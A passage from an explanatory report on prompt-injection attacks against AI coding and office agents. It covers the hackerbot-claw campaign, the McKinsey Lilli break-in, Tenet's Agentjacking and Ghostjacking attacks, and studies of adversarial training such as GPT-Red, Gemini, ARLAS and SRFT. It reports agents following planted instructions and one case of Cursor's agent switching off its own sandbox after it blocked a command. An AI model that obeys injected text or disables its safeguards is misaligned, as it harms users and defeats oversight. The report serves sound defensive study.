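| Google's samples | Task file and model address | Real files, effects unclear | Sells the detection service |

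The most detailed results come from demonstrations, and most of the evidence comes from companies that profit from concern about agents. These companies' technical claims are still fairly credible, because the vendors of the affected software confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. The companies' estimates of how common the danger is deserve more caution. As of 5 November 2026, OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* reported no known attacks using one of the Claude Code flaws, which was rated 8.7 out of 10.

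### Has the attacker already broken in?

NVIDIA reported its Codex attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised library already poses, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. The malicious library was already running code inside the project, so it could have inserted the delay without Codex.

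The same objection applies to much of the invoice agent's configuration. An attacker who controls the server that holds its settings may also be able to read the bank login stored there, and would then gain little by rewriting the bookkeeping rules. On this view, configuration tampering mostly results from an ordinary break-in, and the remedy is to prevent the break-in.

Other vendors stop taking responsibility once the user decides to trust a folder. In 2025, Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions in shared rules files using invisible characters. Cursor replied that this risk was the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning about hidden text. In 2026, Forever showed that a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the user's disk through the browsers built into Anthropic's and Microsoft's coding tools. Both companies declined the reports because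 the user would already have agreed to trust the project, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

Gal Weizman of Forever replies that the tools are unusable in a folder the user doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is his observation rather than a measured result, and his company would benefit if customers agreed. But users do have to judge a project at the trust prompt, before they have used it, and many can't tell what its settings files do.

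A better reply to the objection is to compare the access an attacker needs with the access they gain. Suppose an office assistant may edit the invoice agent's bookkeeping rules but can't make payments. If the assistant plants a rule that makes the agent pay a false account, they have gained the agent's ability to make payments by editing a text file. The objection holds only if whoever can edit the file could already do everything the agent can.

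An attacker can sometimes change an agent's configuration with even less access than the assistant has. A website can put an AGENTS.md file in a visitor's Downloads folder. A contributor to a shared project can change settings that take effect on every colleague's computer. Filing a bug report may also be enough. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark from Concordia University that plants attacks in the bug reports coding agents read when asked to fix a problem. It reports a 79 percent success rate for attacks that target AGENTS.md. The benchmark uses 696 variations on six original reports from two projects, so the rate may not hold for other software.

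The attacker gains something even in the NVIDIA case. Codex would include the delay in its own work and leave it out of its summary, so a hurried reviewer might accept it more readily than a change from an unknown library. NVIDIA made a similar point to OpenAI about the limits of reviewing changes by hand. Hiding the delay this way makes the attack harder to spot, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim that the library was already dangerous.

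Agents can often edit their own settings, but the objection also assumes that people control the configuration and agents only read it. In Forever's tests, Codex and Claude Code both made the harmful settings changes after reading a text file. The attacker had no direct access to those settings and used the agents' access.

An agent may even weaken its own protections without being told to. In another of Forever's tests, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and Cursor's agent asked the user for permission to run it. The user approved with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page had suggested this. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

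An attacker may have easier targets than configuration files. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack that used only a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The README recommended running a security script. When a developer asked the agent to test the project's security, the agent assumed the script was part of the job and ran it, which started the attacker's program. The AI Now Institute built the attack and tried it on Claude Code with three recent models and on Codex with GPT-5.5.

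Changes to Claude Code's settings files trigger a warning about trusting the folder, but the README triggered no warning. Anthropic had released three fixes for attacks through configuration files in the previous six months, and this attack avoided all three. As vendors protect configuration files better, attackers may have more reason to start with ordinary content such as a README. The program that the README launched ran directly on the developer's computer, where it could then edit the agent's settings to make the attack last.

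## Have AI attackers gone after organisations' agents in practice?

In 2026, AI-driven attackers targeted organisations' agents, or the systems behind them, in at least three documented cases. An account called hackerbot-claw tried to make two organisations' Claude-based agents act against their owners. Those attempts failed, but it broke into several software projects through ordinary flaws. A security company's agent got into the database behind McKinsey's internal AI assistant, which included the assistant's system prompts. In a laboratory test, another security company had one AI session write an attack that a second session carried out. All of these attackers appear to have been general-purpose models given a goal, rather than GANs or models trained against their targets.

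### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026 and began attacking well-known open-source projects a week later. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent", named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its model and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) published a detailed account, *hackerbot-claw*, on 1 March for StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated software builds. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* says the attacker used the personal agent OpenClaw. depthfirst had found a way to switch off OpenClaw's approval settings.

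Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub, and many projects run automatic checks on each proposal. The attacker looked for projects whose checks ran a stranger's code with access to the project's credentials. According to the account's public notes, it worked from a list of 9 classes of flaw with 47 variants. The flaws it exploited were known mistakes in setting up these checks and had nothing to do with AI.

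The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used software vulnerability scanner. The attacker used a stolen access token to make the project private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious code editor add-on under Aqua's name.

In *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the AI security company Pillar, Cohen (2026) reports that the add-on tried to start five coding agents on the developer's computer, with their approval prompts switched off and with instructions to collect passwords and keys and send them out. The attacker therefore controlled both the agents' instructions and their approval settings without having to edit a configuration file. One version of the add-on would have created a repository in each victim's GitHub account. Cohen found no such public repositories, so that version may have had no victims, although stolen data could have left by other routes.

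### Two agents that refused

The ambient-code/platform project used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The reviewer loaded its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from the proposal, so anyone who proposed a change could also rewrite the reviewer's instructions. The attacker replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions to alter the README, save the change to the project and post a false approval.

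The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and posted a public warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that resembled an ordinary review policy. The reviewer refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

The reviewer's tool list was a second barrier. According to Sharma, the reviewer could only read proposals, list issues and post comments, so it couldn't have changed the README even if it had followed the instructions. The tool list would have blocked two of the attacker's three requests, but the reviewer could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a busy maintainer to accept the proposal.

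Other settings had made the attack possible. The project let any GitHub user start a review and gave the review process permission to change the code. Anthropic's documentation warns against the first setting, and its examples give the review process read-only access. The software recorded a security warning during the attack, but the review went ahead.

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, was another target. Its engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attack in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Datadog uses Claude as an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the attacker filed two reports containing instructions for the agent. One told it to label every open report, and the other told it to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The agent ignored both instructions and carried on sorting.

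The injected text referred to specific rules in the agent's system prompt, so the attacker had grey-box access. The project is public, so the attacker may have read the rules there. Knowing the rules wasn't enough to fool the agent. Even a successful edit to the file would have achieved nothing, because it named a user who didn't exist.

These four refusals are encouraging, but they don't show that either agent would withstand a persistent attacker. The attacker made only two attempts on each agent, and most of its instructions had little to do with the agent's job. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 percent chance of getting an injection past Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 percent chance against the older Sonnet 4.5.

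### How many targets did it compromise?

Published counts of the campaign's targets and successes differ. At different points, Sharma says that the attacker ran code in at least four of seven targets, compromised five of seven, and ran code in at least six. Cohen counts six targets, four of them compromised through the same kind of mistake in the automatic checks. BoostSecurity lists eight targeted repositories. Hamsen and colleagues count activity in nine repositories belonging to six organisations, but give no total for the campaign's successes.

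Much of the disagreement disappears when the targets are listed separately:

| Target | Sharma's account | What other accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Attacker's code ran and stole a token | Cohen agrees, but doesn't know whether anyone used the token |
| Akri | Attacker's code ran | Cohen agrees |
| Trivy | Attacker took over the whole repository | BoostSecurity dates the token theft earlier |
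| Datadog's code scanner | Attacker's code probably ran | Hamsen and colleagues confirm it, with no secrets exposed |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Attacker's code probably ran | Cohen calls this unconfirmed |
| RustPython | A command started but failed | Cohen doesn't include this target |
| ambient-code/platform | Reviewer refused | Cohen agrees |
| Datadog's bug-sorting agent | Not included | Hamsen and colleagues report two refusals |

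The attacker's code therefore ran in at least four projects and probably in a fifth. The outcomes described as "compromised" ranged from a failed command at RustPython to the loss of Trivy's entire repository.

Datadog's case shows why the outcomes differed so much. The company's own AI system for spotting malicious proposals raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first one arrived. This was too late to stop the attacker's command, which had run after 17 seconds but failed. A second attempt succeeded 18 minutes later, and the attacker added a harmless change to a side branch of the project. Datadog's limits on permissions stopped the attacker from altering the main branch or the releases, and there were no important secrets to steal.

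### How autonomous was the attacker?

Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot, but Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, while a language model wrote the attacks and carried them out. The account sometimes uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests heavy automation. But someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the program that updated its public profile by hand. About half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began to update that profile much less often, as a person might do to attract less attention.

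The evidence is less clear-cut than either description. At awesome-go, the attacker took 11 minutes to go from a test to stealing a token, and Cohen cites this interval as a sign of both machine speed and human judgement. Even the model's name is self-reported, taken from the account's own profile.

The agent may not have stolen the token that did the most damage. BoostSecurity found that a throwaway account had attacked Trivy about five hours before the main campaign began, using a known script for extracting secrets from memory. The account most likely obtained the token then, according to BoostSecurity. A Trivy maintainer thinks the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. A month earlier, the throwaway account had tried a similar attack on a test project that may have been a security training exercise. If so, the attacker rehearsed before attacking real targets, but by practising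 a known technique rather than training a model.

On 19 March, after hackerbot-claw had disappeared, an attacker released a version of Trivy that stole credentials. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) could not yet explain how the attacker had got back in. Aqua later said it had not replaced all the exposed credentials after the first attack, according to iTnews' *TeamPCP hackers deface Aqua Security's internal GitHub*.

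Proulx thought the February attacker was also behind the March attack. The security company SOCRadar instead attributes the February theft to hackerbot-claw and the March attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Trend Micro links TeamPCP to malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. According to SOCRadar, a token that an AI-driven attacker stole helped TeamPCP reach software that other AI systems depend on.

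### McKinsey's assistant

Lilli is an AI assistant that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss client work. On 9 March 2026, the security company CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into the system behind Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Consultancy.uk's *McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files* gives the cost of model use as $20.

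The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of the system's access points, 22 of which didn't require a login. One of those 22 had a SQL injection flaw, a type of weakness known since the 1990s. The agent used the database's error messages to refine its queries over 15 rounds until they returned real data, without needing to manipulate Lilli's model.

CodeWall says the database contained 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts. Some later reports described all 95 as system prompts. Lilli's prompts were in the same database, so CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command and changed the advice consultants received.

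McKinsey confirmed the flaw, which is the best evidence that the break-in was possible, and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Support for the other claims is weaker. CodeWall doesn't say that it altered a prompt, only that an attacker could have. It also says it limited its testing to what it needed to confirm each flaw.

McKinsey told The Register that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. CodeWall also listed 728,000 files as accessible, but McKinsey replied that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk, ig.technology reports.

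In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) points out that these statements may all be true, because data can be reachable without anyone reading it, and someone can read it without taking a copy. CodeWall's figures may describe records its agent retrieved or just the size of the database, and CodeWall published no screenshots or technical proof to settle this. Kiledjian also doubts the claim that a changed prompt would leave no trace, since that depends on what the database logs.

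CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the announcement before agreeing on a publication date. That makes major fabrication less likely, but it doesn't mean that McKinsey endorsed every figure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* provides no independent support, since the only report it lists is CodeWall's own.

Kiledjian and D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, both describe the break-in as an ordinary failure of application security. D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo works on AI security, argues that AI affected how much damage was possible, not how the attacker got in. That seems right, because the same flaw in a database of invoices could have exposed or altered the invoices, but in Lilli's database it could also have changed the assistant's behaviour for tens of thousands of users.

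The case also shows that such an attack may soon require little skill. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a popular free scanner missed it too. However, CodeWall sells automated attacks as a security test, and its announcement ends with an invitation to potential customers. It also claims that no human was involved, but its staff decided to attack McKinsey after the agent suggested it as a target. Price maintains that McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws authorised the test, but Kiledjian questions this.

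### An attack written by another AI

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, has published two sets of attacks on coding agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Tenet's founders previously worked on Cisco's AI security product. Tenet launched publicly in June 2026, the same month it disclosed an attack it calls "Agentjacking".

Agentjacking uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Companies often expose the key for submitting these reports, so an outsider can send a false one that contains instructions. If a developer then asks a coding agent to fix the error, the agent may run the attacker's code, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code.

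That figure comes from working companies rather than simulated offices, so it is some of the best evidence that agents in ordinary use will follow planted instructions. Dividing it by the 2,388 organisations whose keys Tenet found would not give a success rate, because many of those organisations may not use a coding agent with Sentry. Sentry responded by adding a filter.

In August, Tenet presented "Ghostjacking", a broader set of attacks, at the DEF CON security conference. One of them starts with a web request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks. The firewall copies the attacker's text into its log, which an agent later reads when an analyst asks it to review blocked requests. The agent treats the text as a security finding and, as a fix, redirects the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. The invoice agent would have the same problem if it reviewed a log of rejected invoices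 that included their full text.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying this attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent.

According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that had refused hackerbot-claw's instructions at ambient-code. The outcomes probably differed because of the wording and the task. Tenet's text looked like something the analyst had asked the agent to handle, while hackerbot-claw asked a code reviewer to deface a project. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 was also easier to fool when the attacker's request resembled part of the user's task.

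Tenet also tested whether an AI could devise such an attack. It ran two sessions, one as the attacker and one as the target, with memory switched off so neither had information about the other. Whenever the target refused, its explanation gave the attacker clues about what wording it would accept, and the attacker revised the request until the target carried it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet called this a "self-exploit", which suggests that both sessions used the same model.

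The nine-in-ten figure is for the Cloudflare attack, and the press accounts give no success rate for the attack that the AI wrote. Tenet's description shows that the method worked at least once in a laboratory, where the attacker could read every refusal. The fraudulent supplier usually couldn't read the refusals. But ambient-code's reviewer published its reasons for refusing on a page that the attacker could read, and the attacker's second attempt was more subtle than its first. It is unknown whether the published reasons influenced the second attempt.

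Tenet identified 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. An outside search would miss some, but six is far fewer than the 250 implied by Infosecurity Magazine's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Half is close to the share that use Datadog or Cloudflare, but a company using either product is vulnerable only if an agent also reads its logs and has permission to act on them.

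Tenet says the real solution is software that watches what an agent is about to do and can stop it. This advice fits Tenet's business, but the company also released a free tool and recommended measures that don't require its products, such as blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default.

### General-purpose models with a goal

None of these attackers resembles a GAN, and there is no sign that any of them was trained against its target. If hackerbot-claw's profile was accurate, it used a commercial model that customers direct with written instructions. Tenet's attacking session changed its wording between attempts. CodeWall doesn't name its agent's model, which may have had some general training in hacking. But the company says the agent began with no inside knowledge of Lilli, so it would have had no copy to train against.

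These attacks also used far fewer attempts than training requires. The attacker filed two injections against each Claude-based agent and made six attempts on awesome-go over 18 hours, and CodeWall's agent needed 15 rounds of queries. AutoInject may use 260 attempts on a single test case, and PISmith's training schedule uses tens of thousands of messages. A general-purpose model can also look for another way in when one fails. An attacker model trained only to write injections would not have helped exploit the flaws that gave access to Trivy or Lilli.

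Spies have used general-purpose models in a similar way, though against organisations' computer systems rather than their agents. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that Claude Code carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in one campaign. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that people had to build the framework that organised this work, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage group that used AI to automate and speed up its operations.

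The known cases over-represent attackers who wanted publicity. The hackerbot-claw account kept a public record of its successes, and CodeWall and Tenet were advertising their services. A criminal who had trained a model against a particular agent would have good reason to keep quiet. An investigator who found the attack message in a company's mailbox probably couldn't tell whether it was written by a model trained for the attack, a general-purpose model or a person. Evidence that a trained attacker was used would probably have to come from the criminal's computers, or from a model provider that had noticed the thousands of practice attempts.

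## Does training an agent against an attacker make it safe?

Training an agent against an attacker usually makes it harder to fool, sometimes much harder. But in three of the main studies, the best attack developed against the trained agent still succeeded in 17 to 95 percent of test cases. The training can also make an agent less useful, and it gives little protection once an attacker has changed the agent's configuration.

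### A minimax problem

Adversarial training looks for the agent weights θ that solve

min_θ E[max_a L(θ, x, a)]

Here x is a user's task, E is the average over tasks, a is any text the attacker could plant, and L measures how bad the outcome is. For the invoice agent, L could be 1 if a payment to the wrong account reaches the queue, and 0.2 if the agent fails to process a genuine invoice. Without the second penalty, an agent that never paid anyone would get a perfect score.

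A GAN's objective also combines a minimum with a maximum, and in both cases training alternates between two learners. A GAN's developer keeps the generator, which makes the samples, but in adversarial training the developer keeps the agent, which receives the attacker's samples. A GAN's generator can in principle match the data exactly, whereas an agent may have no perfect defence. For example, honest suppliers sometimes change bank accounts, and a forged notice of a change can match a genuine one word for word.

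Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible messages of 30 tokens. Developers instead use the best attack they can find, which may be much weaker than the best one that exists. Suppose one trick fools the invoice agent 40 percent of the time and another fools it 30 percent of the time, but the attacker model finds only the first. If training cuts the first trick's success rate to 2 percent and doesn't affect the second, the developer will measure a worst case of 2 percent when the real one is 30 percent.

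### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI uses adversarial training on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. In December 2025, OpenAI described the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker model thinks of an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before choosing a final version.
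4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to repeat what worked.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. The agent learns to ignore the injection and stick to the user's request.
6. OpenAI releases the new agent, and the search continues.

OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find where to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. The December update followed the discovery of a new class of attack. According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

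OpenAI hopes that white-box access to its models, knowledge of its own defences and a great deal of computing power will keep it ahead of outsiders. But an outsider can study the agent after release and needs to find only one important weakness that OpenAI missed. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the new agent improved.

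### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑Red* that it had used a later attacker model, also called GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6, and that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model of that name learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender train at the same time. In each round, the system picks a task, a defender, a place for the injection and a goal, such as sending out a password. GPT-Red experiments on the defender, then submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out, such as text in the wrong format for a tool's output. The attacker scores if the defender fails, and the defender scores if it resists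 and finishes its task. GPT-Red faced many different defenders so that it would learn to probe for weaknesses instead of memorising one model's quirks.

GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios on a copy of an earlier injection contest, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than automated attacks. GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an agent from the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

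GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One family of attacks that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10 percent of the time on Sol. These are impressive improvements, but the 0.05 percent figure covers direct injections, which the user types, while the invoice agent's main problem is text from strangers. The figure also measures resistance to an attacker that GPT-5.6 trained against, although the test scenarios were new.

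Other attackers have done better against the same family of models, including the one in *Climbing the Hill* that trained against GPT-5.6 Terra. The benchmark and the kind of injection were different, so those results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they are more relevant to a company whose attackers won't use GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved".

### What happened to Gemini

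*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5. The team generated varied conversations in which the model used tools, planted thousands of successful attacks in them, and produced correct responses, which ignored the attacks and did what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and added reinforcement learning. Google tested the improved model with attacks prepared against that model.

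The tests checked whether an attacker could steal a user's passport number through an email or a calendar event. Google included the email tool in training but left out the calendar tool. Two attack methods, TAP and Actor Critic, produce ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of odd tokens. The table gives the share of test cases in which each method's best attack text worked.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
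|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success of about 47 percent, which appears to mean percentage points, since the average of the six rates falls from 89 to 42 percent. Most of the drop came from Beam Search almost ceasing to work. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still worked nearly every time on the calendar. Building TAP's attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

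Shi and colleagues first ran an easier test, using 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model, but succeeded 18 percent of the time on the new one. The researchers say that without further tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

In the calendar test, a simple warning worked better than the training. Shi and colleagues added a message after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information, and TAP then succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5. The warning may be less useful in practice, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and the researchers suspect that it suits their simple tests too well. They call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

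Google used the same three methods to generate training attacks and to test the trained model. Even the adaptive tests therefore provide little evidence of how well Gemini 2.5 would resist an entirely different kind of attack.

### Training both sides at once

Google prepared its attacks and then trained the model on them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) criticises this kind of sequence because attackers overfit to weaknesses that later disappear, while defenders are always behind. It proposes Self-RedTeam, in which one model keeps learning as both attacker and defender. The method deals with harmful answers in chat, not with agents that use tools.

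*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to web agents with a method called ARLAS. The attacker plants text on a web page to try to make the agent leak made-up private details. If it succeeds, the attacker gets +1 and the agent −1. If the agent finishes the user's task, the scores are reversed. If the agent neither leaks nor finishes, both get −1. The researchers call this a zero-sum game, although the scores don't sum to zero in the last case. This last rule helps the defence because an agent that refuses to do anything always gets the lowest score.

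An agent and an attacker trained together can cycle, as the two networks in a GAN can. The agent learns to resist the attacker's current trick, A, and forgets how to resist an earlier one, B. The attacker then returns to B, and the agent has to relearn that defence. Suppose training against either trick cuts that trick's success rate to 5 percent but lets the other's rise to 60 percent. A developer who tests only the latest trick sees 5 percent after every round, while an attacker who tries both can always find one that works 60 percent of the time. An agent that held both tricks to 20 percent would be safer, even though it would do worse on the developer's test.

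To prevent cycling, ARLAS trains the agent against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, which pushes it toward new attacks. The original agent, based on the open model Gemma 3 12B, leaked in 55 percent of episodes against the strongest attacker. After training, the rate was 34 or 37 percent, depending on the set of tests. An agent trained only against the latest attacker leaked in 41 percent of episodes.

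Another comparison suggests that training the attacker helped only modestly. An agent trained against a language model that revised its failed attacks, but was never itself trained, leaked information in 39 percent of episodes. ARLAS, which also trains the attacker, lowered that rate by about five percentage points.

The method did not clearly help the second model, Qwen3 14B. The strongest attacker made the original agent leak in 12 percent of episodes and the fully trained agent leak in 17 percent. That attacker had trained against increasingly robust agents, so it may have specialised in exploiting the weaknesses that remained. Against weaker attackers, the trained agent did about as well as the original.

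The gains were also smaller on AgentDojo, whose tasks were not used in training. The attack success rate there fell from 6.3 to 5.4 percent for Gemma and from 1.6 to 1.4 percent for Qwen. The researchers present the Gemma result as evidence that training against all earlier attackers is critical. But a rival method that always pairs the latest agent with the latest attacker also reached 5.4 percent, so the result is weak evidence for that claim.

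In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on self-play for chat models, Jaques (2025) makes a stronger theoretical claim. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve by changing only its own behaviour, the defender would respond safely to any adversarial prompt. This guarantee depends on reaching the equilibrium, which real GANs often fail to do. Jaques reports that the approach reduced harmful outputs by 95 percent, which is a good result but means that some attacks still work.

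### New attackers against defended agents

A fairer test is to finish training the agent, freeze it, and then train a new attacker against it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, did this with their own defence. The method, SRFT, works in four stages:

1. Plant malicious instructions in records of an expert agent completing ordinary tasks.
2. Let the agent being trained propose its own next actions, some of which follow the malicious instructions.
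3. Ask a stronger model to explain why the expert's action was better and what harm the others could have done.
4. Fine-tune the agent to write that kind of explanation before it acts.

In SRFT, the agent learns from its own mistakes on 38 malicious tasks. These tasks are fixed in advance, and no attacker model learns during training. The success rate of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack fell from 7.6 to 1.3 percent against Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.0 to 1.1 percent against Qwen3-8B.

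The researchers then used RL-Hammer to train new attackers against each model on InjecAgent, the simpler benchmark. The attackers succeeded in 98.5 percent of cases against the original Llama model, 69.5 percent against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 17.5 percent against the SRFT version. For Qwen, the rates were 59.5 percent before SRFT and 17.0 percent after. SRFT is a real improvement, since attackers have to work much harder and succeed far less often. But a company that looked only at the AgentDojo results might expect one attack in 100 to succeed, while trained attackers succeeded about one time in six on the simpler InjecAgent.

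The explanations of failed actions seem to account for most of the improvement. When the researchers left out the comparison with the agent's own mistakes, the final attack success rate against Qwen was 65 percent instead of 17, even though the agent still learned to identify the injection and restate the user's goal.

Even 17 percent may be too low, because a stronger attacker such as PISmith might find weaknesses in the SRFT agents that RL-Hammer missed.

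Another way to check for overfitting is to test the agent against an attacker that was not used in training. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent together with an attacker and a third model that generated new tasks. They wanted tasks that the agent solved about half the time, because it learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. The attacker was rewarded only when its injection turned a successful run into a failure, so it got no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

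Training raised the agent's task completion rate from 48 to 57 percent under attack from the models it had trained against. The improvement carried over to Kimi-K3, a much larger model that it had never faced, where the rate rose from 23 to 31 percent, but the agent still failed most tasks under that attack. The trained agent completed 81 percent of tasks when it wasn't attacked. All the attacks took place in a simulated web, and the simulator could remove buttons that the task needed, so some of the failures may not have been the agent's fault.

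Developers can also try to cover more kinds of attack. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that constructs whole tasks to expose unsafe tool use, and reports better robustness without a loss of general ability. Wider coverage should reduce overfitting, but it can't include every attack someone might invent.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) found that newly trained attackers could beat Go programs that had defences against earlier attacks. Go has fixed rules and a limited set of legal moves, whereas an office agent has to handle any text a stranger might send. If defenders can't yet fix one known kind of weakness in Go programs, they have little reason to expect to fix every weakness in the invoice agent. However, a fraudster usually can't practise against the agent a million times, which gives its owner one advantage.

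### The cost in usefulness

Adversarial training doesn't always make an agent worse at its job, as this table shows. The attack success rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared between methods.

| Model and method | Attack success, before | After | Tasks completed without an attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, ARLAS | 55% | 34–37% | 38% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SRFT | 7.6% | 1.3% | 27.8% | 37.1% |
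| Qwen3-8B, SRFT | 17.0% | 1.1% | 60.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SRFT | 10.9% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

The models that improved completed fewer than 40 percent of their tasks before training. Both methods also teach the agent to use tools, so the improvement probably comes from that practice rather than from learning to resist attacks. For comparison, an agent trained on the same tasks as the ARLAS agent, but without an attacker, completed 59 percent of them, three percentage points more than the ARLAS agent.

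The two Qwen models started out better at the tasks, and both got worse after SRFT. Qwen3-8B completed about 15 percent fewer. If the invoice agent had the same drop on its 40 invoices a day, the clerk would handle about four more by hand. That extra work may be worthwhile for a company whose agent pays large invoices, but not for one whose agent only files them.

The large developers report little or no loss of capability from adversarial training. Shi and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 performed as well as other top models on a public leaderboard, but this doesn't show how it would have done without adversarial training. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested the model for unnecessary refusals, but its announcement gives no scores for either. These companies can mix adversarial examples into a much larger training programme, which may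 explain why their models lose less capability than small ones do.

### When the attacker can change the configuration

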